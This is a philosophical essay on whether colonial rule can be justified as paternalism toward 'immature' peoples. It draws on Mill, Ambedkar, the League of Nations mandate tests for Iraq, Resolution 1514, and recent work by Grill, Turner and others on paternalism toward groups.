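Some critics from outside the highest caste did prefer British rule. In 1916 a group of non-Brahman politicians in Madras issued a manifesto against home rule, arguing that only the British could hold the balance between creeds and classes. Brahmans were about three per cent of the province's population but won most of the government posts open to Indians. The signatories had a real grievance, although many were prosperous.

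Their choice could have been reasonable, since a person who expects oppression from his neighbours may prefer a distant ruler who neglects him. But his request for the ruler's protection doesn't bind other people, and he may withdraw it. An official who relies on such support needs to find out how many people share the view and whether they still hold it, but neither Dufferin nor Taft let the poor vote on the matter.

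### Schooling and people's judgment of their own interests

Ambedkar's criticism also bears on the group-heterogeneity objection. Suppose 50 of a country's 1,000 adults have been to university, and a critic of foreign rule complains that the ruler has wrongly treated those 50 as incompetent. The ruler could fully answer this complaint by apologising to the 50 and giving them seats on a council, while ruling the other 950 as before.

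Congress leaders sometimes argued in a way that invited this result. Naoroji said in 1885 that Indians had "come of age" and, thanks to their rulers, were now "sufficiently advanced" to know the value of representation. This was certainly true of the delegates in front of him, but the phrase suggests that people who were less advanced could wait for representation. Mehta was more explicit in 1890, saying that the masses could not yet put their political demands into words and that their educated countrymen therefore had a duty to do it for them. His argument answered Dufferin's question about who should speak for the people while accepting Dufferin's opinion of them.

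The charge of elitism is therefore fair against some uses of the objection. The objection is about competence, and it protects only the educated if one assumes that competence comes from schooling. Dufferin assumed this. He gave figures for people who could read, people who knew English and people with degrees, and treated the rest as unable to judge public affairs.

Ambedkar rejected the assumption in 1929, in a report to the British commission that was reviewing India's government. He wanted every adult to have the vote and thought that people who insisted on a literacy test were wrong to assume that illiterate people must be unintelligent and that literate people must know more. Untouchables had a particular reason to object to such a test, since the people who had kept them out of school would have gained votes by it.

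How much schooling matters also depends on the kind of decision. A cultivator who has never been to school may be unable to draft a budget or judge a currency reform, but he knows whether the canal water reached his field, whether the tax collector took a bribe, and whether his landlord's agent beat his son. A graduate in Calcutta knows none of this unless somebody tells him. Choosing between two candidates who promise to do something about the canal depends much more on the cultivator's knowledge than on the graduate's.

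This reply has a limit, because someone can know that he is suffering without knowing why, and he may vote for a remedy that makes things worse. If grain prices rise, he may blame a local merchant when the cause is a failed harvest in another province. But educated voters make such mistakes too, and they deal with them by listening to people they trust, reading newspapers and changing their minds at the next election. An illiterate voter can do most of this if someone reads the newspaper aloud.

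To protect everyone, the objection needs two more premises. The first is that the ruler bears the burden of proof for every adult, and must meet it with evidence about how people run their own lives and choose representatives, not about their schooling. He then cannot infer that 950 adults need a guardian from the fact that they have no degree. The second is that a person's claim to a vote depends on having to live under the laws, as Mill thought when he defended voting as a means of self-protection. Being abler than his neighbours then gives a person no right to speak for them without their agreement.

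Some adults, such as those with severe dementia, will still be unable to run their own lives and may well need a guardian. But other people should be able to question and replace the guardian, whose authority does not extend to the neighbours.

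## Whether a society can be immature when its members are not

The strongest reply to the group-heterogeneity objection is the collective reading of "this people is immature", which takes it as a claim about a society's institutions rather than its individual members. On this reading, a defender of foreign rule can grant that Naoroji and thousands of other Indians were competent, and that an unschooled cultivator knows his own interests. Competent people can still lack a court that everyone obeys, an army that fights as one, or a treasury that collects what it is owed.

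A made-up example shows how it could be true. In a valley of a thousand households, people often quarrel over water. An honest and learned judge offers to hear the quarrels, but he has no constables. A household that goes to the judge gains 10 if the other side accepts his decision and loses 2 if it does not. A household that uses force gains 3 either way. If *p* is the chance that the other side will comply, going to the judge is better when

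10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 3,

which means when *p* is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. If households expect most of their neighbours to comply, they will use the court and it will work. If they expect few to comply, they will use force and the court will fail. The same households, equally intelligent and honest, can end up either way, so an examiner who tested every one of them could not tell from the results whether the valley had a working court.

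### Mill on the power to co-operate

Mill, in *Civilization* (1836), held that no measure of the progress of civilization is more accurate than the growth of a people's power to co-operate. He called a people civilized, in part, when its arrangements for protecting persons and property work well enough that most people rely on them, rather than on their own strength, to defend their interests. Whether a society passes this test would depend on whether it has a working court.

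Most of Mill's evidence came from war. The Spaniards fought Napoleon with enthusiasm, he wrote, but their leaders could not act together. The English had conquered the native states of India one at a time, as the Romans had conquered their neighbours, because the victims could not form an alliance.

The Indian case supports the collective reading better than Mill noticed. Most of the soldiers in the East India Company's armies were Indians, and they drilled, marched and fought to a common plan. Indians could therefore co-operate in war, but the native states had no arrangement for co-operating against the Company.

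But Mill explained the failure to co-operate by faults in individual people. The "savage", he wrote, cannot bear to give up his own will for a common purpose, and the slave cannot keep to a rule when nobody is standing over him with a whip. If that were the whole explanation, the members themselves would be immature, and the collective reading would add nothing to the distributive one. The valley shows that co-operation can also fail among people who are neither wilful nor stupid, when each household uses force because it expects its neighbours to do the same.

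Mill also claimed that only civilized nations had ever been able to form an alliance. The Six Nations are a counterexample. Five of them formed a league before any European power governed them, and it lasted for centuries.

### The three conditions for representative government

Mill gave a more careful account in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He argued that a form of government suits a people only if they meet three conditions. They must be willing to accept it, or at least not so unwilling that nobody can establish it. They must be willing and able to defend it, or it will not last. And they must be willing and able to carry out the duties it gives them, or it cannot serve its purposes.

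A nation that will obey only certain ancient families fails Mill's first condition if it is offered a republic. A people that wants free government but will not fight for it, or hands its liberties to a great man in a moment of enthusiasm, fails the second. A people fails the third if its voters sell their votes, or if its members would rather hide a criminal than help catch him. Mill accused "the Hindoos" of perjuring themselves to protect the man who had robbed them, but he also wrote that people in some European countries had until recently walked past a stabbing in the street because they considered it the business of the police. He thought such habits usually came from earlier bad government, which had taught people to see the law and its officers as enemies.

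These conditions are more useful than the comparison with nonage. They vary with the form of government, so a people might be unready for an elected parliament but able to run a monarchy or a league of towns. Applying them also requires detailed knowledge of the people being judged. Mill wrote that a people's capability "can not be pronounced on by any sweeping rule", which is hard to reconcile with putting all "backward" societies in one class.

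The village is Mill's best example of competent individuals who lack a joint capacity. He said that people in an ancient city or an Asiatic village may have run a fairly effective popular government on that scale and still have no habit of dealing with interests that many such communities share. Suppose 500 villages each have a good council and the same river floods them all. Even if every councillor is able, no council can build the embankments alone, none will tax its own people to protect the others, and an invader can take the villages one by one. Mill knew of no case in which such communities had learned to feel themselves one people without first being subject to a common central authority.

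### Where the judgment about individuals returns

Several scholars think that Mill was judging societies throughout. In *Liberty Abroad* (2013), Georgios Varouxakis reads Mill as treating civilization as a characteristic of whole societies, not of individual minds. Tunick (2006), in *Tolerant Imperialism*, answers critics who say that Mill wanted to turn Indians into English individualists. He reads Mill as holding that civilizing a people meant establishing the rule of law and the ability to carry out joint projects, such as protecting people from natural disasters. If so, a people could become civilized and keep its religion and most of its customs. Tunick also points out that Mill feared civilization would weaken individuality, because people who constantly act together can get lost in the crowd.

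Others read the same texts as judging individuals. According to Chiu and Taylor, Jennifer Pitts argued in *A Turn to Empire* (2005) that Mill offered only a rough contrast between barbarians and civilized people, and that by development he meant the development of individual minds. Chiu and Taylor reject this and describe the stages Mill planned. The despot first teaches obedience and patient work, then replaces rule by his own will with rule by law. Chiu and Taylor suggest that secure landholdings at fixed rents would fit the second stage, since a peasant who keeps whatever he produces beyond the rent has a reason to plan and save. Later the people must learn to resist tyranny and acquire a common nationality.

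This makes Mill's theory richer, but it is still partly about individuals. Prudence and self-control are traits of individuals, and a peasant who already has them has nothing to learn from a stage designed to teach them. Mill judged characters and institutions together and expected each to improve the other.

The judgment about individuals matters most in Mill's argument for foreign rulers. He asked whether a native monarch or elite could cure a people's prejudices and ignorance, and answered that they would probably share the people's general weaknesses, while foreigners from a more advanced society would not. This assumes that even the ablest natives have these weaknesses, and Naoroji's record is evidence against that. The collective reading cannot support this assumption, because if a society's defect is that it lacks a court, that is not a flaw in the characters of its best lawyers.

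Mill recommended another path for societies in which a small part of the population is far more advanced than the rest. A strong ruler would come from that class, and an assembly of the same class would question him and raise objections. Mill thought the assembly might in time grow into a national parliament, and he said the English Parliament had developed in essentially this way. He suggested nothing of the kind for India, although the British were by then educating a class that could have filled such an assembly.

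### How readiness became a legal test

After the First World War, the victors took colonies and territories from Germany and the Ottoman Empire. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations applied to those whose peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the harsh conditions of modern life. It entrusted their "tutelage", a word for the guardianship of a minor, to "advanced nations". These guardian states, called mandatories, had to report every year to the League's Council, and a permanent commission examined their reports.

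League mandates fell into three classes, A, B and C. Under an A mandate, the League provisionally recognised certain former Turkish communities as independent nations, and the mandatory was to give them advice and assistance until they could stand alone. Iraq, Syria, Lebanon and Palestine were in this class. Under a B mandate, which covered much of Germany's former territory in Africa, the mandatory governed the territory directly but had to forbid abuses such as the slave trade. Under a C mandate, it could govern the territory as part of its own, as in South West Africa and several groups of Pacific islands.

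The drafters said that the mandate should depend on a people's "stage of development", but their reasons for the C mandates also included a sparse population, small size, distance from the centres of civilization and closeness to the mandatory's own territory. South West Africa, for example, went to South Africa, which it bordered. None of these reasons is a defect in a people, or even in its institutions.

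Article 22 also applied only to peoples whose rulers had just lost a war. No commission asked whether the Algerians or the Vietnamese could stand by themselves, because France had won. The wishes of the former Turkish communities were to be "a principal consideration" in choosing the mandatory power, but they had no right to refuse one. An American commission that toured Syria in 1919 reported strong opposition to French rule, and France received the mandate anyway.

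For ten years nobody defined what standing alone required. In 1929 Britain announced that it would recommend Iraq for League membership in 1932. *The Proposed Termination of the Iraq Mandate* remarks on how unusual it was for a great power to try to convince a sceptical outside body that its dependency was ripe for independence. The Council asked the Permanent Mandates Commission what general conditions a territory had to meet to stand alone. The Commission's *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931) list several debates on the question that June, as well as a discussion of "the Political Maturity of Iraq".

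The Commission decided that a country had to meet five tests before its mandate could end:

- a settled government and an administration able to keep essential services running;
- the ability to maintain its territory and its political independence;
- the ability to keep the peace throughout the country;
- enough revenue for the normal needs of government;
- laws and courts that gave equal and regular justice to everyone.

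It also had to give the League guarantees, including protection for minorities and freedom of conscience. JTA's *League of Nations Council and Palestine Report*, a news agency dispatch, records that the Council approved these conclusions.

The five tests apply almost entirely to the society rather than to its members. None of them concerns the average intelligence, honesty or schooling of the inhabitants, and an inspector could apply them without examining any private person. This makes them much better than Crawfurd's evidence about races. But they do not include elections either. Iraq was a monarchy whose king the British had helped install, and a native despot with a good army and a full treasury could have passed the tests.

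### Iraq's emancipation and what followed

The Commission's members had doubts about Iraq. JTA's *Palestine to Be Left As Only State Under a Mandate* reports that one of them, Pierre Orts, questioned whether Iraq could govern itself and cited Britain's own report for 1929, which made many unfavourable remarks about the country's leaders and people. Britain had its own reasons for changing its mind. Iraqis resented the mandate, and the treaty of alliance that the two governments signed in June 1930 let Britain keep air bases in Iraq after independence.

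At the session that autumn the Commission discussed what it called the "emancipation of Iraq", another term from the law of minors. The Permanent Mandates Commission's *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931) show it going through the tests of administration, territory, internal order, finance and courts. It also had petitions from Kurds in Iraq and from a London committee for the country's non-Muslim minorities. In January 1932 the Press Association's *Britain's Iraq Mandate* described the protection of minorities and foreigners as the most important condition. The British high commissioner, Sir Francis Humphrys, had told the Commission that Britain would be morally responsible if Iraq proved unworthy of the confidence placed in it. Iraq joined the League on 3 October 1932.

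In August 1933 Iraqi troops killed hundreds of Assyrian Christians, many of them at the village of Simele. The killings count against the view that questions about readiness are always a pretext. The Commission had identified the danger correctly, but the guarantee it obtained was a written promise that the League could not enforce.

This does not mean that Britain should have gone on governing everyone in Iraq. The army that carried out the massacre was able to act together. Outsiders had good reason to restrain the Iraqi government, but that reason was to prevent harm to others. It would have supported protection for the Assyrians, such as foreign observers on the spot or a safe place to settle. The Commission had discussed a resident League representative in Iraq to supervise the guarantees to minorities. Such a measure would have addressed the danger without putting the whole population,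 including the Assyrians, back under a guardian.

The result also seems to have depended heavily on what the mandatory power wanted. Britain, which had secured its bases, argued that Iraq was mature. France signed treaties in 1936 that would have made Syria and Lebanon independent within a few years, but the French parliament never ratified them, for reasons unrelated to Syrian courts or finances. At its last session, the League's Assembly recalled in its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946) that it had helped Iraq reach "complete independence". British troops had invaded Iraq in 1941 to overthrow a government that favoured Germany, and they were still there.

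### Resolution 1514 and the Congo

The United Nations at first kept the idea of trusteeship, but later took nearly the opposite view in General Assembly Resolution 1514. According to the resolution, "inadequacy of political, economic, social or educational preparedness" should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. The Assembly passed it on 14 December 1960 by 89 votes to none. Nine countries abstained, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States.

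The resolution also called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of dependent territories, without conditions or reservations, which ruled out delay even when concern about a country's readiness was sincere. A colonial power might otherwise have argued that the clause did not cover sincere concern, because a pretext is an insincere reason. The Assembly denied that a territory had to have good courts and a trained administration before independence, without claiming that every territory had them.

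The delegates had a difficult example in the Belgian Congo, which had become independent on 30 June that year with fewer than thirty university graduates among its African population and no African officers in its army. Within a week the soldiers mutinied, and within two weeks a rich province had announced its secession. People died because the country seriously lacked joint capacities.

Belgium had governed the Congo since 1908, but it opened the first university there only in the 1950s and kept Africans out of the officer corps. Naoroji's "moral drain" explains the resulting lack of experience well, since a people cannot gain experience in posts that foreigners reserve for themselves. More years of the same rule would have done little to fix this. The case for delaying independence would have been stronger if Belgium had been training its successors and had offered a date, but then the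 country would also have been better prepared.

The resolution shares a weakness with the Commission's tests. It gives "all peoples" the right of self-determination but condemns any attempt to break up a country's territory. In practice, "a people" meant the population within a colonial border. A Kurd in Iraq could point out that outsiders had decided he was an Iraqi before anyone asked whether Iraqis could govern themselves.

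### From a missing institution to a foreign ruler

The members of a society that lacks a working court may still want one. The households in the valley probably would, since each gains 10 when everyone uses the court and only 3 when everyone uses force. An outsider who supplies constables with the households' agreement overrules nobody. Mill made this point about England in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Factory workers might all be better off with a nine-hour day, yet each might have to go on working ten hours unless the others stopped too. A law could then give effect to the workers' own judgment of their interests.

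Help of this kind is not paternalism, and it need not involve foreign rule. From the late twelfth century, many Italian cities hired a magistrate, called a *podestà*, from another city because they could not trust their own leading families to judge one another fairly. He usually served for six months or a year, and the city examined his conduct before he left. These cities lacked an impartial court and brought in an outsider to run one, but they kept the power to choose and dismiss him.

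The absence of an institution supports foreign rule only if the people cannot build the institution themselves or with help they would accept, the foreign ruler is able and willing to build it, and the benefit is large enough to justify ruling people against their will. Even then, it justifies power only over the missing institution. If a country cannot run a navy but has excellent village schools, its lack of a navy does not justify foreign control of the schools.

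Mill doubted that foreign rulers usually meet these requirements. He thought a minister responsible to the British Parliament was about the worst way to govern India, because British voters knew nothing about the country. Such a minister, with his council, had governed India since 1858. Mill wrote that people who govern another country can choose only between despotisms, and that despots who neither see nor hear their subjects may well be worse than those who do. He called rulers who did not even aim at their subjects' improvement "selfish usurpers". But his remedy was a better-informed despotism, run by professional administrators.

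Mill judged settlers differently. He approved of the full control over their internal affairs that the colonies "of European race" had received. A rebellion in Canada in 1837 had helped bring this about, and Mill compared England to an elder brother who bullies the younger ones until one of them resists. Although he called the habit of obedience the first lesson of civilization, he did not treat the rebellion as a sign that Canadians lacked it. He did not apply the same reasoning in the Indians' favour when much of northern India rose against the East India Company in 1857.

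### Learning to be free

Immanuel Kant argued that a people lacking the habits that free institutions need can acquire them only by first being free. In a note in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he wrote that he was uncomfortable with clever men who said that a people working to establish civil freedom was not ripe for it, and who said the same about freedom for a landowner's serfs and freedom of belief for human beings in general. If people had to be ripe for freedom before they could have it, he argued, freedom would never come. He accepted that their first attempts would be clumsy, and more dangerous than life under the orders and care of others, but he thought people learn to use their powers only by making such attempts.

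Kant had no objection if rulers, under the pressure of circumstances, postponed freeing people for a very long time, but he rejected the principle that people who are subject to others are essentially unfit for freedom. So his note refutes a doctrine of permanent incapacity more clearly than it refutes Mill, who wanted despotism to end.

The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay made the same point with a joke in an 1825 essay on Milton. He compared politicians who hold that no people should be free until it is fit to use its freedom to the fool who would not go into the water until he had learned to swim. Macaulay was defending the English revolution of the 1640s against people who dwelt on its crimes and absurdities. He thought that the more oppressed a people had been, the more ignorant they would be, and the more violent their revolution. He wrote that "there is only one cure" for the evils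 of new freedom, which is freedom itself. He compared a newly freed people to northern soldiers camped in a wine country, who are drunk at first but sober after a few months, and to a prisoner dazzled by daylight when he leaves his cell.

Macaulay did not apply this to India. In an 1833 speech in the House of Commons, he said that India could not have a free government, and that a firm and impartial despotism was the next best thing.

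The comparison with swimming can also support the other side. Sensible beginners learn in shallow water with a teacher nearby, and Mill thought people learn to co-operate in the same way. He wrote in "Civilization" that the only way to learn anything is to do something of the same kind "under easier circumstances". A defender of gradual reform can therefore accept Macaulay's joke and still propose holding elections for town councils before elections for a national parliament.

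It is reasonable to reply that people should begin with a small share of self-government, but this counts against despotism, because a subject who only obeys gets no practice in self-government even on a small scale. Mill thought that Englishmen of the lower middle class gained a good deal from serving on juries and in parish offices, and that any share in public business, however small, was useful. By this standard, a guardian who wants his ward to mature should hand over some decisions early and keep adding to them. Taft's local elections and the reforms the Congress asked for were steps of this kind. A long period without any elected institutions is very hard to defend as training for them.

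Both comparisons leave out the danger to other people. A bad swimmer mostly endangers himself, while a new government can endanger a minority, as happened to the Assyrians. That danger is a reason to put protections in place before independence, not a reason to think that people will learn toleration while someone else makes their decisions.

### Who is being paternalized?

Paternalism overrides someone's will. On the distributive reading, that will belongs to each member of the people. On the collective reading, it seems to belong to the society, which raises the question of whether a society can have a will. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups can. On their account, a group is an agent if its members are organised so that the group as a whole forms beliefs and aims and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. A company or a working parliament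 can do this, unlike the people in a railway station.

Their work also gives the clearest example of a group that reasons badly even though every member reasons well. In it, three councillors discuss an embankment and vote on each question.

| | Is there enough money? | If there is enough, should we build? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
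| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each councillor's answers are consistent, the majority's are not, since the council has decided that there is enough money, that it should build if there is enough, and that it should not build. A society's decisions can therefore be incoherent without any fault in its members. But the council can fix this by changing its voting procedure, without anyone having to rule the councillors. It could vote only on the first two questions and accept whatever follows from them, or vote only on the third.

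If the 500 villages have no institutions for acting as one, they are not a group agent on List and Pettit's account, and there is no common will for a ruler to override. He instead overrides the wills of individuals and of smaller groups that do act as one, such as village councils and merchants' associations. On the collective reading, these individuals may all be competent. Forcing an embankment on a competent villager for the villager's own good is hard paternalism. If the ruler does it to save the villages downstream, his reason is to prevent harm to others, and he should say so. He cannot answer the villager in either case by saying that "society" is immature.

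If the society can act as one, it has at least part of the capacity that the ruler says it lacks. It may still decide badly, as when a parliament borrows until the treasury is empty. An outsider who then takes over its finances overrides the will of a group that is, in a sense, incompetent. This is the strongest case for paternalism toward a group, and something like it happens within states. In 2013 Michigan appointed an emergency manager to run the insolvent city of Detroit. But Detroit's residents could vote for the governor who appointed him, whereas Indians under British rule could not vote for the secretary of state for India.

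A society also has no welfare apart from that of its members. List and Pettit themselves hold that what is good for a group matters only because of what it does for individuals. So a ruler who overrides even an incompetent parliament does it for the sake of the society's members, takes away their means of acting together, and owes them a justification.

Mill saw how treating a group in this way affects its members. Discussing the settler colonies, he argued that the imperial service should be open to colonists, even though few would ever hold high office. His reasoning, which applies to Indians as much as to Canadians, was that when a government denies one person an advantage because of something he shares with everyone in his community, they all feel it as an affront.

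### Three accounts of what is wrong with colonial rule

Philosophers who write about self-determination disagree about how much a group's joint capacities matter. Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman make them central in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009). They argue that a group has a right to govern itself if it is able and willing to do what makes a state legitimate, which is to protect its members' human rights adequately and respect the rights of everyone else. In their view, outsiders who rule such a group, even well, wrong its members by treating them as unable to do something they can do together.

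This is a much better test than the one the League used, because a despot with a good army and a full treasury would fail it. But under this test, groups that cannot protect human rights still have no right to govern themselves, and a defender of empire might think that is enough to justify imperial rule.

Even if a group has no right to govern itself because it is not able to, that does not give any particular outsider a right to rule it. If a man cannot manage his money, his neighbour does not automatically become his guardian. The outsider would also have to be able to govern, and many colonial governments used forced labour and imprisoned people without trial. If foreigners hold every senior post, the group has no chance to show its ability, so an honest judge has to ask what it could do if it held those posts.

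Anna Stilz, in "Decolonization and Self-Determination" (2015), asks which theory best explains why decolonisation was morally required. She thinks it is not enough to say that colonial governments were unjust or that their subjects had no democratic representation. An empire could in principle reform its courts, or annex a colony and give everyone in it a vote in a much larger state, and the people could still object. She argues that people have an interest in making their political institutions together with others whom they accept as partners, and that colonial subjects could not affirm the institutions they lived under as their own.

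On this view, a foreign ruler does not remove the wrong by building the missing court. But Stilz's account applies most easily to people who already want to govern themselves together. The 500 villages may have no such wish, and Ambedkar doubted that untouchables could regard a government of higher-caste Hindus as their own. Self-determination in Stilz's sense may therefore require federal arrangements or guaranteed representation as well as the foreigners' departure.

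Lea Ypi argues in "What's Wrong with Colonialism" (2013) that colonial rule is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. Her argument does not depend on whether the colonised were already a nation, had a state or owned the land. On her account, a conqueror who brings the 500 villages under one government and gives them good judges still wrongs them, because he alone decides the terms of their association with him.

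Of the three accounts, Ypi's gives the most direct answer to the collective reading, because people do not need a working court to be owed equal terms. A critic can object that it covers too much, since native oligarchies also deny equal terms to those they rule. Ypi accepts that colonialism is one of a larger class of wrongs. A harder objection is that equal terms may be impossible for a time, as when a government has collapsed and outsiders have nobody to negotiate with. An emergency administration may then be excusable, but the administrators should immediately start looking for people to negotiate with.

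Much of Iraq rose in revolt against the British in 1920, when they received the mandate, and the British suppressed the revolt before setting up a monarchy. On Ypi's account, the Iraqis had a complaint against Britain from that year on, whatever the state of their courts and finances. The Assyrians had a similar complaint against Iraq in 1933.

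## When a paternalist rule may cover a population

Seat-belt laws restrict many competent adults for their own good, and some of them object. If one competent objector were enough to make such a rule wrong, the group-heterogeneity objection would apply to seat-belt laws as well as colonial rule. Anyone who wants to reject colonial rule but keep seat-belt laws has to explain how the two differ.

### One measure, many people

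Philosophers usually define paternalism as something one agent does to one other person. But most real measures affect many people, and Kalle Grill, in *Paternalism by and towards Groups* (2018), argues that the same measure can be paternalist toward only some of them. On his account, paternalism means interfering with a person for her benefit and against her will. Each of these three conditions may hold for only some of the people a measure affects.

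If someone clears the sleeping pills out of a shared house to protect a suicidal housemate, the measure is paternalist toward that housemate. It merely burdens another housemate who only has trouble sleeping now and then, because he loses the pills and gains nothing. A speed limit protects pedestrians who never drive, but it does not interfere with them, so it is not paternalist toward them even if they oppose it. Most chainsaw buyers are glad that the law keeps unsafe saws out of the shops, and only the libertarian buyer, who would rather judge the risk himself, can complain of paternalism.

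People under one rule also differ in competence, so the rule may be soft paternalism toward one person and hard paternalism toward another. The Punjab Alienation of Land Act of 1900 shows how all these differences combine. Moneylenders were taking over peasants' farms, so the government of British India forbade members of certain "agricultural tribes" to sell land to outsiders without an official's permission. The ban was soft paternalism toward a peasant about to sign a contract he did not understand, but hard paternalism toward one who fully understood it and wanted the highest price. A peasant who welcomed the ban had no complaint of paternalism, and a labourer without land had nothing to sell. The moneylender lost business for other people's benefit. So there is no single answer to whether the Act was paternalist, and a single answer is even less likely for an empire.

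The rulers' reasons differ too. Grill notes that hundreds of legislators may vote for the same law, some to help the people it restricts, some to help others and some to advance their careers. In Punjab, officials also feared that peasants who lost their land would rebel. Some philosophers call an action paternalist only if benevolence is the sole reason for it, others if it is the main reason, and others if it is one reason among several. None of these proposals explains how to combine the reasons of several hundred people. Grill finds it simpler to ask, for each person and each reason, whether someone is interfering with that person against her will and for her good. This approach fits the group-heterogeneity objection, because particular people can make that objection too.

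Grill's analysis also applies to Lord Dufferin's claim that British rule stopped India's communities from dominating one another. Suppose three people stand in a circle, each wanting to punch the one on his left, and a bystander keeps them apart. All three are safer, though they may all object. Grill does not count this as paternalism, because each is safer as a result of the bystander restraining somebody else. Stopping two men who wanted to fight each other would be different if the risk was part of what they wanted. If Dufferin was right about the danger, keeping the peace in India was more like separating the three people in the circle, and his reason was to prevent harm to others.

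Grill makes an exception for people who want to face a danger without a protector. Interfering with their attackers for their sake is paternalism, because being unprotected is part of what they want. Gandhi took this position in 1942, when he told the British to leave India to God or, if that was too much, to anarchy. Protecting Indians from anarchy was therefore paternalism toward Gandhi, but not toward a villager who feared his neighbours and wanted the police to stay.

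Grill deliberately leaves out the question of whether a group, and not just its members, can be a target of paternalism. He also leaves out the prejudice against communities, classes and nations that leads others to treat them paternalistically. His method can show which Indians the British treated paternalistically, but not whether that treatment was worse because the rulers chose them for being Indian.

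### When most people agree

In the 1980s, the philosophers Richard Arneson, Gerald Dworkin and Joel Feinberg each defended a version of what Grill calls the willing majority view. On this view, a measure that restricts and benefits everyone in a group is not paternalist if most of them consent to it and the government adopts it for the benefit of those who consent. It may still be unfair to those who object. The usual examples are banning duelling and adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay.

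The view is attractive because a town with one set of pipes cannot give fluoride only to the people who want it. If 900 of 1,000 residents want fluoride for their own teeth, the council can truthfully say that it is acting for them and that the other 100 are bearing a side effect.

Grill objects that once we know who welcomes the measure and who does not, calling the whole measure paternalist or not adds nothing. Either way, the 100 are still drinking water they did not want. He also thinks it arbitrary to draw the line at half, because people may have very different amounts at stake. Suppose the state bans a rare and dangerous drug. Most people welcome the ban because it slightly reduces their already tiny risk of coming across the drug. A small minority, who are likely to abuse the drug, oppose the ban but benefit far more from it. The willing majority view implies that the ban is not paternalist,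 though nearly all the benefit goes to people who do not want the ban.

His other objection is that people may consent for the sake of others. If 600 of the 1,000 residents vote for fluoride, but 400 of those voters have excellent teeth and want to protect careless neighbours, only 200 want it for themselves. The 400 are using their votes to impose a benefit on other people, which looks more like organised paternalism than a way to avoid it.

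Bengtson and Pedersen, in *Affirmative Action, Paternalism, and Respect*, apply these objections to policies that give members of disadvantaged groups an advantage in university admissions. Some of the intended beneficiaries oppose such policies. Clarence Thomas, a Black justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote that his Yale law degree "bore the taint of racial preference". In one American poll from 2022, 47 per cent of Black adults supported a ban on considering race and ethnicity in admissions, and in another that year, 59 per cent said that race or ethnicity should not be a factor. On the willing majority view, the same policy could then be paternalist or not depending on the poll question. Bengtson and Pedersen conclude that a policy can be paternalist toward even a small unwilling minority, but they accept that wide support makes it more likely that the government is acting for the people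 who want the policy.

That concession keeps the useful part of the view. Majority support does not remove the objectors' complaint, but it lets the government reply that other people want the measure for themselves and cannot have it separately. A colonial government could not give this reply, because it had not asked people what they wanted. Millions of cultivators did not consent by staying silent, and a ruler who treated their silence as consent would have had to explain why he would not let them vote.

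### Whether a general law insults anyone

Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher, thinks paternalism is worse when a state treats everyone alike. He compares a friend who offers you $50 to visit a natural park with a government that subsidises visits for everyone. The friend knows you and has reason to think you need the encouragement, whereas the government treats all its citizens as if they could not appreciate nature unless someone paid them to.

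Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues the opposite. He imagines a stranger who puts park tickets through letterboxes at random because she thinks people in general neglect nature. This is odd, but hardly insulting. A second anonymous sender gives you a ticket because she knows you and has noticed that you in particular neglect nature. Although she has much better information than the first, her act is much more objectionable.

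Turner's explanation is that the first writer has not judged you. In the same way, a legislature that subsidises parks or requires seat belts judges that some people will choose badly, but it does not know who, or even how many. Nobody has to submit to an official's scrutiny or have his neighbours learn that he needs help. The law is more a part of everyone's surroundings than an opinion about any one person. Turner connects this with Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect", which holds that public institutions should not look into how capable each citizen is. Unlike Carter, Turner thinks a state may assess how well its citizens choose, but he agrees that it should usually do so without singling anyone out.

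If Turner is right, a blanket rule has an advantage over an individual test. Elias Hill's case may illustrate this. Canadian examiners asked him to recite the catechism before they would release him from Indian status.

But the advantage is limited to avoiding insult. A driver who wants to travel without a seat belt loses that option whether or not anyone thinks badly of him. Turner accepts this, and says a general law is unjustified if the liberty or autonomy people lose outweighs what they gain. Naoroji, too, objected mainly to who governed him, and would have done so even if every viceroy had been polite.

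Turner's argument also fails when a law singles out one people. He says himself that a measure loses the advantage of generality if it picks out groups because their members are more likely to need it. Even his example of a scheme that pays city people to visit the countryside and country people to visit museums could confirm what each group already thinks of the other. In an empire, everybody knew which people the rulers considered unready. If a law covered all Indians and no Englishmen, an Indian could tell what the government thought of people like him, even if the law named no individual.

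Turner also argues that a state cannot look down on a citizen as another person can, because it does not make good or bad choices about a life of its own. In his words, it "doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts". But in an empire, the comparison is between two peoples. When the League of Nations entrusted some peoples to "advanced nations", it claimed that one set of people managed its affairs better than another. Turner adds that the advantage of an impersonal state disappears if citizens have good reason to suspect their governors of contempt. A subject who had read Crawfurd would have had such a reason.

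Quong compares paternalist laws to imprisoning every member of a racial group because one unknown member has committed a crime. Turner replies that imprisonment violates innocent people's rights, picks them out by a stigmatising feature and perpetuates a historical injustice, while a park subsidy does none of these things. This is a good defence of the subsidy, but it does not support despotism over a people chosen for its supposed backwardness. Such despotism stigmatises the people's members and, if they have a right to a say in their government, violates that right.

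### Protecting one group more than others

Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024), in *Paternalistic Discrimination*, examine policies that restrict the members of one social group for their own good. They argue that there is something wrong with such a policy even if it succeeds, because it denies the group's members the authority to decide what is good for them while other people keep that authority. This wrong is comparative, so it adds to whatever is wrong with paternalism in general. But they do not claim that it always outweighs the benefits, and they describe a dilemma that arises when groups face different risks.

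A made-up case illustrates the dilemma. In a port, 10,000 women and 10,000 men walk home from late shifts. Robbers injure 40 of the women and 10 of the men each year. A night curfew for women would reduce the number of women injured to 10 a year.

| Policy | Women injured | Men injured | Who loses the right to go out at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curfew | 40 | 10 | Nobody |
| Curfew for women | 10 | 10 | Women |
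| Curfew for everyone | 0 | 0 | Everyone |

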